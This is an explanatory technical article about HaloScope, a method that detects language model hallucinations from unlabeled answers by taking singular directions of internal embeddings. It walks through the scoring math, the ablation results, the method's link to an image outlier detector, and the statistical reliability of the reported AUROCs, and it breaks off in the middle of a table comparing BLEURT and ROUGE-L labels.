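# Recovering a hallucination subspace from unlabeled language model generations

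## Why look for hallucinations without labels, and what is there to work with?

Large language models answer questions in fluent, confident prose whether or not the answer is right. Researchers call the wrong answers hallucinations. Hallucination detectors give each answer a risk score, so that a user or a filter can treat the doubtful ones with care. Some detectors compare several answers to the same question, or use the probabilities that the model gave to its words. Others use the numbers that the model computes internally while it processes an answer, but these detectors usually need training examples labeled true or false. *HaloScope* (Du, Xiao and Li, 2024) proposes a method that doesn't need labels. It gathers a model's own answers, finds the directions in which the internal numbers vary most, and uses those directions to guess which answers are false.

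### What counts as a hallucination

A dataset pairs each question with one or more reference answers, and the working definition of a hallucination is a model's answer that does not match them in meaning. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 16 detectors on 17 datasets, defines the target as a function that equals 0 when the answer agrees with a truthful response and 1 otherwise. The label does not depend on what caused the error or how confidently the answer is worded.

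Some researchers think this is a mistake. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, want to keep the term for confident errors, since a reply such as "I don't know" at least warns the reader. They audited the text-based papers with "hallucination" in the title at five major conferences from 2021 to 2025 and found that only 35% define it as a confident or plausible error. Of 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 agreed that hallucination and expressed uncertainty are different things, but only four said their own work had kept them apart. The disagreement affects how detectors are scored, because every study must decide what to do with refusals. Li and colleagues leave them out of the scoring. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), a re-evaluation of several detectors, counts them as hallucinations, so a detector can score better there just by spotting refusals.

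The quick way to match an answer to the reference is to compute a similarity score and apply a cut-off. Du and colleagues use BLEURT, a neural network that rates how close two texts are in meaning, and count an answer as truthful if it scores above 0.5 against the reference. They repeat part of the work with ROUGE-L and the same cut-off. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, allowing gaps, and combines the share of the answer and the share of the reference that this sequence covers into one score.

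This method can mislabel both correct and false answers. If the reference is "Paris" and the answer is "The capital is Paris", the shared run is one word, which covers all of the reference but only a quarter of the answer. The balanced score is 0.4, so a correct answer gets the label "hallucination" because it is a full sentence. If the reference is "Neil Armstrong was the first man on the Moon" and the answer is the same sentence with Buzz Aldrin's name, seven of nine words still match. The score is 0.78, so the false answer passes as truthful.

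The other way to label answers is to give a second language model the question, the reference and the answer, and ask it whether the answer is correct. Li and colleagues use GPT-4o-mini as such a judge. *The Illusion of Progress* compared both kinds of label with the judgments of three human annotators on 200 answers. The annotators agreed with only 40% of the "wrong" labels from ROUGE-L (with a cut-off of 0.3), but with 74% of those from the judge model. Both methods identified 96% of the answers that people considered wrong. The sample deliberately included many cases on which ROUGE-L and the judge disagreed, so these figures are not error rates for ordinary answers, but they make it fairly clear that judge labels are more accurate, though still not fully reliable. *HALP* (2026), a study of models that take images as well as text, found that a GPT-4 judge matched the human consensus in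 97% of 200 cases.

### How to grade a detector

Nearly all of these studies grade detectors by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen hallucinated answer a higher risk score than a randomly chosen truthful one.

If a detector gives two hallucinated answers the scores 0.9 and 0.4, and three truthful answers 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1, there are six pairs of one hallucinated and one truthful answer. The hallucinated answer scores higher in every pair except 0.4 and 0.7, so five of the six are in the right order and the AUROC is 0.83, which many papers print as 83. Random scores give 0.5 on average. Negating the scores of a detector with an AUROC of 0.2 makes it a good detector, with an AUROC of 0.8.

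AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it needs no threshold. But it can't be used to choose one, or to predict how many of the flagged answers will be false. Its reliability also depends on the accuracy of the labels. *The Illusion of Progress* tested a detector based on perplexity (how improbable the model's own words were, by its own probabilities) on answers from the model Mistral-7B to a set of search-engine questions. For the same answers and risk scores, the AUROC was 0.852 with ROUGE-L labels and 0.584 with judge labels.

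### The numbers inside the model

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a series of layers. Each layer computes a vector, or list of numbers, for every token. OPT-6.7b and LLaMA-2-7b, two open models that the early studies used, have 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers. The model uses the last layer's vectors to calculate the probability of each possible next token.

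Here, an embedding is the vector at one chosen layer and one chosen token for a question together with its answer. The token is usually the last one, because in these models a token's vector can draw only on the text up to that point, so only the last token's vector can reflect the whole question and answer. Du and colleagues put the question before the answer and take the last token's vector, while Li and colleagues by default average the vectors over all the answer's tokens. The layer is harder to choose in advance. One reason to try the middle layers is that layers near the input deal mostly with low-level features of the text, and the last layer deals mostly with the choice of the next word.

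The simplest way to test whether these vectors contain information about truth is to train a supervised probe, a small classifier that takes embeddings as input and learns from truth labels. This approach started with Azaria and Mitchell (2023), *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, whose probe is called SAPLMA. They built 6,084 statements known to be true or false on six topics, mostly from tables. For example, a table of chemical elements gives the true statement "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1", and substituting a value from another row gives the false statement "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34". They ran each statement through the model, recorded the activations at one of five layers between the 16th and the 32nd, and trained a network with three hidden layers to output the probability that the statement was true. They always tested the probe on a topic it had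 not seen in training.

At the best layer, the probe classified 71% of sentences correctly for OPT-6.7b and 83% for LLaMA-2-7b, where guessing gives 50%. The same network got 54% right using sentence vectors from BERT, an older and smaller language model. If the wording of the sentences were enough to classify them, BERT's vectors should have worked nearly as well.

Probes were less accurate on sentences that the model wrote itself. Azaria and Mitchell had OPT-6.7b continue from true statements, kept 245 factual sentences, and tested probes trained only on the tables and the other ready-made statements. The 20th-layer probe, previously the best, fell to 60% accuracy. The 28th-layer probe did best, with 64% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.76. Its accuracy was lower than its AUROC because the threshold was too lenient. The probes classified about 70% of the sentences as true, when just under half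 were. After Azaria and Mitchell used 30% of the sentences to choose a stricter threshold, the 28th-layer probe reached 71% accuracy on the rest.

All such probes may learn patterns specific to a dataset instead of truth. *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024) raises this concern about work that trains and tests on the same or similar data. Holding out a topic only partly addresses it, because five of the six topics came from the same row-swapping method, and a probe could pick up on that method.

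### Why labels are a problem

The two datasets behind SAPLMA also differ in how much work they took to label. Sentences from a table took almost no work to label as true or false, but for the 245 sentences that the model wrote, three people had to search the web and vote. Detectors are needed for text that a model writes, which is the kind that is laborious to label.

Labels also become outdated when the model changes. A truth label applies to a particular model's answer, and a new model answers the same questions differently, so the old labels no longer apply. The new model's vectors are different too. The 700th number at layer 20 has no fixed meaning from one model to the next, so a probe for the old model is useless on the new one. Du and colleagues make this their main argument. Annotation is already laborious, and it has to continue for as long as models and their outputs keep changing.

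The case for working without labels is weaker for questions that already have reference answers, because a judge model can label thousands of new answers without human help. Even without references, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 agreed with the human verdict on 84.4% of the 245 sentences in Azaria and Mitchell's test. The case is strongest where nobody has written down the right answer and no better model is available to supply it. This is true of many questions people ask chatbots, and whoever runs the strongest available model has no better model to use as a judge.

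### The unlabeled collection

What such an operator has in abundance is answers. Du and colleagues describe a pile of them as a mixture of two distributions:

P_unlabeled = (1 − π) P_true + π P_hal

Here P_true is the distribution of truthful question-and-answer pairs, P_hal is the distribution of hallucinated ones, and π is the hallucination rate, the fraction of answers that are untruthful. If π = 0.3, about 300 of 1,000 collected answers are false, but no labels identify them. The form comes from robust statistics, where it is called the Huber contamination model and describes data that are mostly good but partly from a different source.

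The formula assumes very little, since any set of answers can be divided into true ones and the rest. The approach works only if the two groups also occupy different regions of the embedding space and a method can find the difference without labels.

If that works, a detector can be trained on data that accumulates while the model is in use. The data comes from that model and from the questions its users actually ask, and a fresh batch replaces it when the model changes. "Unlabeled" refers only to this training data. Du and colleagues still set aside 100 labeled question-and-answer pairs to choose the layer and other settings, and computing the finished detector's AUROC also requires labels. Even if a method splits the unlabeled generations perfectly into two groups, it still has to decide which group is false, a problem that supervised probes don't have. That choice, called the orientation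 of the score, must be based on something outside the unlabeled data.

### Finding the directions of greatest variation

We can analyze the unlabeled answers with standard linear algebra. The N embeddings form the rows of a matrix F, which has one column for each of the d numbers in an embedding. Du and colleagues used 512 unlabeled answers in their experiments on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. For a model with 4,096 numbers per token, F then has 512 rows and 4,096 columns.

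The first step is to centre the embeddings by subtracting their average from every row. Embeddings from one model tend to have a large part in common, whatever the question. Without centring, the leading direction would mostly point from the origin towards that common part, which doesn't help tell answers apart.

The second step is singular value decomposition, which writes the centred matrix as a product of three matrices, F = UΣVᵀ. The columns of V are mutually perpendicular directions in embedding space. The first, v₁, fits the cloud of points best, in that it maximises the sum of the squared projections of the embeddings onto it. Each later column does the same among the directions perpendicular to all the earlier ones. The diagonal entries of Σ, the singular values σ₁, σ₂ and so on, measure how much of the spread each direction accounts for.

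Readers who know principal component analysis will recognize this. That method takes the covariance matrix of the data, which records how the coordinates vary together, and uses its eigenvectors as the new axes. For centred data the two procedures give the same axes, because

FᵀF / N = V (Σ² / N) Vᵀ.

The left side is the covariance matrix. The right side shows that its eigenvectors are the columns of V and that the variance along vⱼ is σⱼ²/N.

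This calculation doesn't use truth labels, so it finds the direction in which the embeddings vary most, whether or not that direction reflects truth. In a made-up example with only two numbers per embedding, a model gives one true and one false answer about football, and one of each about chemistry. The topic sets the first number to 3 or −3, and truth sets the second to 1 or −1. The four points are (3, 1), (3, −1), (−3, 1) and (−3, −1), which are already centred. The squared projections add up to 36 along the first axis and 4 along the second. The leading direction is therefore the topic axis, which accounts for nine tenths of the variation, and projecting onto it does not separate true answers from false ones. Swapping all four truth labels would not change the result. If truth had moved the points by 3 and topic by 1, the same calculation would have returned the truth axis.

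## How does HaloScope turn unlabeled answers into a detector?

HaloScope uses the leading directions to sort unlabeled answers into two provisional groups, probably false and probably true. It then trains a small classifier to tell the groups apart, and this classifier is the detector. The leading directions may be unrelated to truth, so the sorting depends on an assumption about where false answers fall.

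### Collecting and scoring the answers

The language model answers each question once. Du and colleagues prompt it with "Answer the question concisely", followed by the question and, for reading-comprehension datasets, the passage. They generate the answers by beam search, which keeps several partial answers (here five) while extending them token by token, then returns the most probable one.

HaloScope then embeds, centres and factorizes the answers as described above, which gives F = UΣVᵀ. *INSIDE* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) also decomposes embeddings in its EigenScore detector, but it uses ten sampled answers to one question to measure how much they differ, while HaloScope uses one answer to each of many questions.

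In its simplest form, the membership score of answer i uses only the first direction:

ζᵢ = ⟨fᵢ, v₁⟩²

Here fᵢ is the centred embedding, and the angle brackets stand for the dot product (multiply the matching entries of the two vectors and add the results). Because v₁ has length 1, the dot product is the answer's position along v₁, measured from the centre. Squaring it removes the sign, so the score is the same whether the software returns v₁ or −v₁, which fit the data equally well. But two answers on opposite sides of the centre also get the same score if they are equally far from it along v₁.

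The general version uses the top k directions:

ζᵢ = (1/k) Σⱼ σⱼ ⟨fᵢ, vⱼ⟩², with j running from 1 to k

The factor 1/k is the same for every answer, so it doesn't affect the ranking. The singular values σⱼ do, because they give more weight to directions with more variation. These directions would contribute more even without weights, since the average of ⟨fᵢ, vⱼ⟩² over the collection is σⱼ²/N. Weighting makes the average contribution of direction j proportional to σⱼ³, so a direction with half the leading singular value contributes an eighth as much as the leading one on average, instead of a quarter. Unless the top singular values are close together, the score depends mostly on the first one or two directions, even when k is larger.

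### Five answers worked by hand

Suppose five answers each have a two-number embedding. After centring, the embeddings are (−1, 0.5), (−1, −0.5), (−1, 0.5), (−1, −0.5) and (4, 0).

The squared horizontal coordinates sum to 20, and the squared vertical coordinates sum to 1. The products of the two coordinates sum to zero, so the singular directions are the two axes. The leading direction, v₁, is the horizontal axis, with σ₁ = √20 ≈ 4.47. The vertical axis has σ₂ = 1.

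The squared projections onto the horizontal axis are 1, 1, 1, 1 and 16. With any threshold between 1 and 16, the rule flags only the fifth answer. Using both directions (k = 2) hardly changes this. The general formula gives each of the first four answers a score of ½(4.47 × 1 + 1 × 0.25), or about 2.4, and the fifth a score of ½(4.47 × 16), or about 35.8, which is still about 15 times the others.

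This arithmetic can show only that the fifth answer differs from the rest. It might be the only false answer, the only correct one, or the only one that the model wrote as a long sentence.

HaloScope flags the lone answer on the assumption that hallucinations are a minority and lie farther from the centre than truthful answers. In their conference slides, Du and colleagues explain that truthful embeddings should be close to the origin after centring, so the direction of greatest variance will point towards the hallucinations. The two parts of the assumption are connected because centring puts the origin at the average of all the answers. In the example, four answers at −1 balance one at 4, so the lone answer is four times as far from the origin as the others, and its score, the squared distance, is 16 times as high.

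Du and colleagues say only that hallucinated samples "may" behave anomalously and lie farther out. Their most direct evidence is a plot of scores from the 14th layer of the chat version of LLaMA-2-7b on one reading comprehension dataset, TyDiQA-GP. They describe the separation between true and false answers in the plot as reasonable.

### From scores to a classifier

Answers with ζᵢ above a threshold T go into a candidate hallucinated set, H, and the rest go into a candidate truthful set, 𝒯. An answer's set determines its pseudo-label. Choosing T amounts to guessing the hallucination rate. If T is at the 70th percentile of the scores, 30% of the answers get the pseudo-label "hallucinated", whatever the true share is. Du and colleagues choose T and k with the same 100 labeled pairs they use to choose the layer.

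The original rule always treats high scores as indicating hallucination. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), a team that includes HaloScope's first author, re-implemented the method in *Harnessing Reasoning Trajectories for Hallucination Detection via Answer-agreement Representation Shaping*. They use labeled validation answers to choose k, the percentile for T, and the sign of the score, which determines whether high or low scores indicate hallucination.

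Even so, the orientation can apparently be reversed. Zhang and colleagues tested this version on Qwen3-8B, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. On one random split of TruthfulQA, HaloScope had an AUROC of 34.17 (all AUROC figures here and below are in percent). Reversing the scores would have raised this to 65.83, so the detector had picked up some difference between true and false answers but ranked them the wrong way round.

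Once the pseudo-labels are in place, the training is ordinary supervised learning. The classifier is a network with one hidden layer of 1,024 units. Its input is the whole embedding and not just the membership score. Its output is a single number g, which should be positive for truthful answers and negative for hallucinated ones. Ideally, training would minimise this sum:

R = (share of 𝒯 with g ≤ 0) + (share of H with g > 0)

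Each error rate is a share of its own set, so the smaller set counts as much as the larger one. If H has 100 answers and 𝒯 has 400, one mistake in H adds 1/100 to the sum and one mistake in 𝒯 adds 1/400. These shares change only in jumps, when the classifier's output for an answer crosses zero, so they have no useful slope for gradient-based training. Du and colleagues therefore use the sigmoid loss, a smooth curve that falls from near 1 for a clear mistake to near 0 for a clearly correct output.

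HaloScope trains the network for 50 passes over the data, in batches of 512. The entire unlabeled TruthfulQA collection fits in one batch, so the network gets only about 50 updates. It has over four million weights between its input and its hidden layer, far more than the number of training answers, so in principle it could memorize the pseudo-labels, including the wrong ones.

HaloScope trains a network because the membership score measures an answer's position along only a few directions and ignores the rest of the embedding. The network can use all 4,096 numbers and may find other differences between the two sets. In the original experiments with LLaMA-2-7b, the network did better than the membership score alone on all four datasets.

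To check a new answer x′, the detector takes its embedding, runs it through the network and converts the output to a truthfulness score between 0 and 1:

S(x′) = e^g / (1 + e^g)

HaloScope counts an answer as hallucinated if it scores below a chosen cut-off λ. A network output of g = 2 gives a score of 0.88, and g = −2 gives 0.12. A score of 0.88 doesn't mean the answer has an 88% chance of being true, because the network learned from pseudo-labels, some of which are wrong.

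HaloScope doesn't use the singular directions at this stage. Checking an answer takes one pass through the language model and a very small calculation. Methods that compare ten sampled answers have to generate all ten, which takes roughly ten times as much computation.

### How much the design choices matter

Du and colleagues tested variants of the method on TruthfulQA and TyDiQA-GP, using LLaMA-2-7b-chat and OPT-6.7b. The table gives the AUROC of each finished detector.

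| Variant | LLaMA, TruthfulQA | LLaMA, TyDiQA-GP | OPT, TruthfulQA | OPT, TyDiQA-GP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method as published | 78.64 | 94.04 | 73.17 | 80.98 |
| No singular-value weights | 77.24 | 90.26 | 71.72 | 80.18 |
| Scores summed over all layers | 65.82 | 87.62 | 62.98 | 70.03 |
| Embedding from the block's output | 78.64 | 94.04 | 68.95 | 75.72 |
| Embedding from the attention step | 75.63 | 92.85 | 69.84 | 73.47 |
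| Embedding from the feedforward step | 76.06 | 93.33 | 73.17 | 80.98 |

The choice of layer makes the biggest difference. Summing the scores over all layers, instead of using the single best one, lowers detection performance by 6 to 13 points. Du and colleagues attribute this to the early and late layers, where true and false answers are hard to tell apart. Differences in scale between layers may also contribute. Doubling every number in a layer's embeddings doubles the singular values and quadruples the squared projections, which makes the membership scores eight times as large. Without rescaling, layers with larger embedding values would dominate the sum.

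When HaloScope used one layer of LLaMA-2-7b at a time on TruthfulQA, its AUROC rose up to about layers 8 to 14 and then declined. The paper calls these the middle layers, although they are all in the first half of the model's 32. Its explanation is close to the reason given earlier for trying the middle layers, but it also attributes the decline to overconfidence in the last layers. The experiment shows which layers worked best for one model on one dataset, but it doesn't test this explanation.

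The last three rows show results for embeddings taken from different places within a layer. Each layer is a block with two main steps. The attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, and the feedforward step then processes each token separately. The block adds the results to the vector it received and passes on the sum. This sum worked best for LLaMA-2-7b, by 0.7 to 3 points, but for OPT-6.7b the output of the feedforward step did better than the sum by 4 to 5 points.

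Du and colleagues used the better location for each model in their main results. The figures in this comparison are the same as those results, so the researchers seem to have chosen the location after seeing the test scores. If so, the published OPT results are probably a little too favorable. Anyone who applies the method to a new model also has to choose a location, and the best choice can differ between models.

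Weighting by singular values helps in all four columns, but by less than 1.5 points in three of them. The TruthfulQA test set is a quarter of the dataset's 817 questions, or about 204 answers, so an AUROC near 79 has a standard error of roughly three points. Comparing two variants on the same answers is somewhat more precise because they share much of this error, but the 1.4-point gain could still be chance.

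The number of directions, k, has a moderate effect. Du and colleagues varied k from 1 to 10 on TruthfulQA and got the best results with moderate values. They take this as evidence that a small subspace, rather than a single direction, captures hallucinated answers. This evidence is fairly weak because the test covers only one model and one dataset, and the weights already limit what the later directions can contribute.

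They also varied the number of unlabeled answers:

| Unlabeled answers from TruthfulQA | 100 | 200 | 300 | 400 | 500 | 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 73.34 | 76.09 | 75.61 | 73.00 | 75.50 | 78.64 |

Du and colleagues conclude that performance degrades slightly with less data, but the pattern is not that clear, since 400 answers did no better than 100. Performance rose three points when the last 12 answers were added, and so few answers can hardly have contained that much new information. More likely, results on this dataset move by a few points for incidental reasons, such as which answers happen to be in the sample, or settings that suit the full collection. More encouragingly, 100 unlabeled answers were enough for an AUROC of 73.

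How the model generates the answers seems to matter little. HaloScope scored 78.64 on TruthfulQA and 94.04 on TyDiQA-GP with beam search, and 76.62 and 93.68 with one answer per question sampled according to the model's word probabilities.

The difference was larger when Du and colleagues kept the classifier but replaced the membership score with another way of assigning pseudo-labels. One alternative was semantic entropy, which samples several answers to a question, groups them by meaning and measures how evenly they spread over the groups. With these pseudo-labels, the finished detector for LLaMA-2-7b scored 65.98 on TruthfulQA and 77.06 on TyDiQA-GP. With pseudo-labels from SelfCheckGPT, which looks for contradictions between sampled answers, it scored 57.38 and 52.47. The best alternative was a version of contrast-consistent search, another method that looks for truth in embeddings without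 labels, and it led to scores of 69.13 and 82.83. All of these scores are at least 9 points below HaloScope's, and the alternatives used the same validation set to choose the threshold and other settings. The membership score was clearly the best source of pseudo-labels tested on these two datasets, and the gap is too large to attribute to noise.

### Where the idea comes from

Earlier the same year, *How Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (Du, Fang and colleagues, 2024) used almost the same procedure on images. An image classifier can only assign the classes it was trained on, so it will assign one of them even to an image of an unfamiliar kind of object. Out-of-distribution detection means recognizing such unfamiliar inputs, which the paper calls outliers.

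The SAL (Separate And Learn) method uses a labeled set of familiar images and an unlabeled "wild" collection, in which an unknown share π are outliers. HaloScope later used the same mixture formula for true and false answers. SAL first trains a classifier on the labeled images. For each wild image, it then computes a gradient, a vector that describes how the classifier's weights would have to change to fit that image better. Since the wild images have no labels, SAL uses the class that the classifier predicts.

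Familiar images should have small gradients because the classifier already fits them, and outliers should have larger ones. SAL subtracts the average gradient of the labeled images from each wild image's gradient, finds the top singular direction of the results, and scores each wild image by its squared projection onto that direction. High-scoring images become candidate outliers, and SAL trains a second classifier to distinguish them from the labeled images.

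| Step | SAL | HaloScope |
|---|---|---|
| Vector for each item | Gradient of the classifier's loss | Last-token embedding |
| What it subtracts | Average over labeled familiar images | Average over the unlabeled answers |
| Score | Squared projection onto the top direction | Weighted squared projections onto the top k directions |
| Threshold | A level that, for example, 95% of the labeled images fall below | The value that works best on 100 labeled pairs |
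| Training sets for the final classifier | Labeled images and candidate outliers | Low-scoring and high-scoring unlabeled answers |

SAL worked well in its original setting. In tests with CIFAR-100, a dataset of small pictures in 100 classes, outliers made up a tenth of the wild images. With the cut-off set to accept 95% of familiar images, SAL wrongly accepted 1.88% of outliers on average over five kinds of outlier, compared with 7.80% for the closest earlier method using the same data.

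The filtering step was much less accurate than the finished detector. When the outliers were photographs of textures, it missed 30% of them and wrongly flagged 3.7% of the familiar images. The final classifier, trained on this imperfect selection, wrongly accepted only 5.73% of texture images. This is a good reason to train a classifier on noisy pseudo-labels, though SAL's classifier also had one clean training set.

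### Which guarantees do not carry over

The SAL paper also proves that the procedure works under certain conditions. Let D be the distance between the average gradient of familiar images and the average gradient of the wild collection. The average squared projection onto the line joining these two averages is at least D². The top singular direction maximises the average squared projection, so the value along that direction must also be at least D². Familiar images contribute almost nothing to it, since their gradients are close to the reference, so nearly all of it must come from the outliers. Because outliers make up only a fraction π of the collection, their average score must be at least about D²/π.

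From this, the paper derives limits on both kinds of filtering error, which hold with a probability of at least 0.9 given enough data. The share of familiar images above the threshold T is at most

(8β/T) R* + terms that shrink as the datasets grow.

R* is the lowest average loss that any classifier of the chosen type could achieve on familiar images, and β limits how quickly the gradient can change as the weights change. If familiar images are easy to classify, R* is close to zero and so is this error. For missed outliers, the main error term disappears when

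D ≥ 2.011 √(8βR*) + 1.011 √π.

For example, D must be at least 0.32 when R* = 0 and π = 0.1. Another theorem shows that, under similar conditions, the final classifier performs nearly as well as the best possible classifier of its type.

None of these results applies to HaloScope, and Du and colleagues don't claim otherwise. They offer no theorem of their own and mention SAL only briefly, as work with a different approach and problem formulation.

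The proof fails at the centring step. HaloScope has no labeled set of truthful answers, so it subtracts the average of the unlabeled collection. The centred embeddings then average exactly zero, which makes D zero. The proof then shows only that hallucinated answers have an average score of at least zero, which is already guaranteed because the scores are squared.

HaloScope doesn't meet the other conditions either. SAL's familiar images have small gradients because training has fitted the classifier to them. HaloScope has no comparable step that pulls the embeddings of truthful answers together, so a true answer about football and one about chemistry may be far from each other and from the centre. The theorem about the final classifier relies on a clean training set of familiar images, but both of HaloScope's training sets can contain mistakes.

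A clean reference set of known truthful answers would also remove the need for hallucinations to be a minority. If the four points on the left in the earlier example were false answers and the one at (4, 0) were true, HaloScope would give the true answer a score of 16 and flag it. If the method instead subtracted the average of the reference set, and that average were (4, 0), the true answer would score 0 and the four false ones 25 each.

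## What did the original experiments find, and which labels did they use?

In 2024, Du and colleagues tested HaloScope on four question-answering datasets. TruthfulQA and TriviaQA give the model only the question, so it has to answer from memory. CoQA and TyDiQA-GP also supply a passage to answer from, and CoQA's questions come from conversations about the passage. The models were LLaMA-2-chat and OPT, each in versions with about 7 billion and 13 billion weights. They are small and old by now, but anyone can read their internal vectors, which the method requires.

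For each dataset, the researchers held back a quarter of the questions for testing and 100 for validation. They used the model's answers to the rest as the unlabeled collection.

| Dataset | Questions | Unlabeled | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 512 | 100 | 205 |
| TyDiQA-GP | 3,696 | 2,672 | 100 | 924 |
| CoQA | 7,983 | 5,887 | 100 | 1,996 |
| TriviaQA | 9,960 | 7,370 | 100 | 2,490 |

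The paper gives the dataset sizes and the 512 figure, and the other counts follow from the percentages. All of these questions have reference answers, so the researchers could have labeled the whole collection automatically. They left the labels out to imitate a company with chatbot answers that nobody has checked. The labels for the validation and test answers came from BLEURT with the cut-off of 0.5, not from human readers.

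### Main results

The table gives AUROCs for the two smaller models. "Best competitor" is whichever of ten other detectors did best on that dataset.

| Model and detector | TruthfulQA | TriviaQA | CoQA | TyDiQA-GP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7b, HaloScope | 78.64 | 77.40 | 76.42 | 94.04 |
| LLaMA-2-7b, perplexity | 56.77 | 72.13 | 69.45 | 78.45 |
| LLaMA-2-7b, semantic entropy | 62.17 | 73.21 | 63.21 | 73.89 |
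| LLaMA-2-7b, best competitor | 67.95 | 75.96 | 74.70 | 80.38 |
| OPT-6.7b, HaloScope | 73.17 | 72.36 | 77.64 | 80.98 |
| OPT-6.7b, perplexity | 59.13 | 69.51 | 70.21 | 63.97 |
| OPT-6.7b, semantic entropy | 52.04 | 70.08 | 69.82 | 56.29 |
| OPT-6.7b, best competitor | 63.91 | 71.49 | 71.23 | 75.28 |

HaloScope came first in all eight comparisons, but its lead varied a lot. With LLaMA-2-7b, its lead was 11 points on TruthfulQA and 14 on TyDiQA-GP, but less than 2 on TriviaQA and CoQA. On those last two, the best competitor was lexical similarity, which measures how much ten sampled answers overlap in wording. HaloScope did about as well with one answer, which saves most of the computation. Perplexity also needs only one answer, and HaloScope beat it by 5 points on TriviaQA and 7 on CoQA.

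The comparison slightly favors HaloScope because its settings were chosen using labeled questions from the same dataset, while the other detectors ran with the default settings from their own papers.

Du and colleagues tested the 13-billion-parameter models only on TruthfulQA and TyDiQA-GP, and compared HaloScope with only two other methods, semantic entropy and SelfCheckGPT. On these datasets, HaloScope scored 80.37 and 95.68 with LLaMA-2-13b, and 82.41 and 81.58 with OPT-13b. It beat both methods by at least 5 points each time. Du and colleagues point out that these scores are higher than with the smaller models. The gain is 9 points for OPT on TruthfulQA, but less than 2 points in the other three cases. A larger model also writes different answers and makes different mistakes, so the scores may be higher because its answers are easier to classify.

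The gains from size mostly did not appear with newer models. Park, Du and colleagues (2025) ran HaloScope as a baseline for their own detector in *Steer LLM Latents for Hallucination Detection*. HaloScope's AUROC on TruthfulQA fell from 70.6 with LLaMA-3.1-8b to 67.4 with the 70-billion-weight version. On SciQ, a set of science questions, it fell from 76.1 to 60.3. When the size of the Qwen-2.5 model doubled, AUROC fell from 81.3 to 74.6 on TruthfulQA and rose by about 2 points on SciQ.

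### How much could be chance?

The HaloScope paper gives no standard errors. The estimates here are not from the paper. They use the Hanley–McNeil formula, a common approximation for an AUROC of A measured on n₁ hallucinated and n₀ truthful answers:

SE² = [A(1 − A) + (n₁ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n₀ − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (n₁n₀)

Q₁ = A/(2 − A) approximates the probability that two random hallucinated answers both score above one random truthful answer, and Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A) approximates the probability that one random hallucinated answer scores above two random truthful ones. With A = 0.786, Q₁ is 0.648 and Q₂ is 0.692. The paper doesn't report how many of the 205 test answers were false, but if half were, the standard error is 0.032, or about three points, and the 95% range for the TruthfulQA result is roughly 72 to 85. The range may be a little wider if the classes are uneven.

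The other test sets are much larger, and the same formula gives standard errors of about one point. Chance could easily explain the leads on TriviaQA (1.4 points for LLaMA and 0.9 for OPT), but clearly not the 14-point lead on TyDiQA-GP.

The formula covers only chance variation from the choice of test questions. A trained detector's score also varies with its training sample and random starting weights. Repeating the experiment can show the total effect, and Du and colleagues did this once, with a different random split for LLaMA-2-7b. HaloScope scored 76.39 on TruthfulQA and 94.98 on TyDiQA-GP (94.98 is the table's figure; the text gives 94.89). It again ranked first on both, by 11 and 15 points.

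They write that this "shows the statistical significance" of the approach. Two splits are too few to show that, but they make it unlikely that the big leads were a fluke of one split. The two splits also indicate how noisy the scores are. On TruthfulQA, the score for semantic entropy, which has no training step, still fell from 62.17 to 56.62. On TyDiQA-GP, no detector's score changed by more than 2.3 points.

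The headline figure of 78.64 is probably somewhat lucky too. It is HaloScope's highest score in the paper for LLaMA-2-7b on TruthfulQA. Small changes to the experiment all lowered the score, to 76.39 on the second split, 76.62 with sampled answers, and an average of 74.7 across the runs with 100 to 500 unlabeled answers. A repeat of the whole study would probably score in the middle or upper seventies.

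### The supervised ceiling

Du and colleagues tested how much labels would have helped by labeling every answer in the unlabeled collection and training a binary classifier on the embeddings. With LLaMA-2-7b, this supervised probe scored 81.04 on TruthfulQA, while HaloScope scored 78.64. They call the probe's score an upper bound and conclude that HaloScope "favorably matches" it.

The 2.4-point gap is smaller than one standard error, so this test can't show which detector is better. Both detectors were tested on the same questions, which cancels some of the random error in the difference, but their errors would need a correlation above roughly 0.9 for 2.4 points to be a clear gap. Labels could still help quite a lot. If the correlation is 0.5, the data fit anything from a 4-point advantage for HaloScope to an 8-point advantage for the supervised probe.

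Larger test sets give a better idea. Park and colleagues compared HaloScope with SAPLMA, the supervised probe of Azaria and Mitchell, trained on fully labeled collections:

| Model and detector | TruthfulQA | TriviaQA | SciQ | NQ Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8b, HaloScope | 70.6 | 76.2 | 76.1 | 62.7 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8b, SAPLMA | 78.2 | 83.7 | 77.3 | 62.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-7b, HaloScope | 81.3 | 73.4 | 76.6 | 65.7 |
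| Qwen-2.5-7b, SAPLMA | 81.7 | 82.0 | 81.5 | 67.9 |

NQ Open is a set of general-knowledge questions. The supervised probe did better in all eight comparisons, though sometimes only by a fraction of a point. On TriviaQA it led by 7.5 points with one model and 8.6 with the other, far too much to be noise. This may be partly because TriviaQA is the largest of the four sets and so gave the probe the most labels to learn from. On TruthfulQA it led by 7.6 points with LLaMA and 0.4 with Qwen, so the near-tie in the original study may not hold for other models.

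Calling SAPLMA an "upper bound" is also generous, because it was trained on 512 answers. When Park and colleagues trained their own detector on the fully labeled TruthfulQA collection, it reached 85.5 with LLaMA-3.1-8b, 7 points above SAPLMA. An upper bound measured this way depends on the classifier as well as the labels.

### What happens when the labels change?

Du and colleagues repeated the evaluation of LLaMA-2-7b with labels from ROUGE-L. On TyDiQA-GP, HaloScope went from 94.04 to 91.53, and most other detectors changed by only a few points. On TruthfulQA the order of the competitors turned upside down:

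| Detector, on TruthfulQA | BLEURT labels | ROUGE-L labels |
|---|---|---|
| HaloScope | 78.64 | 74.16 |
| Semantic entropy | 62.17 | 47.01 |
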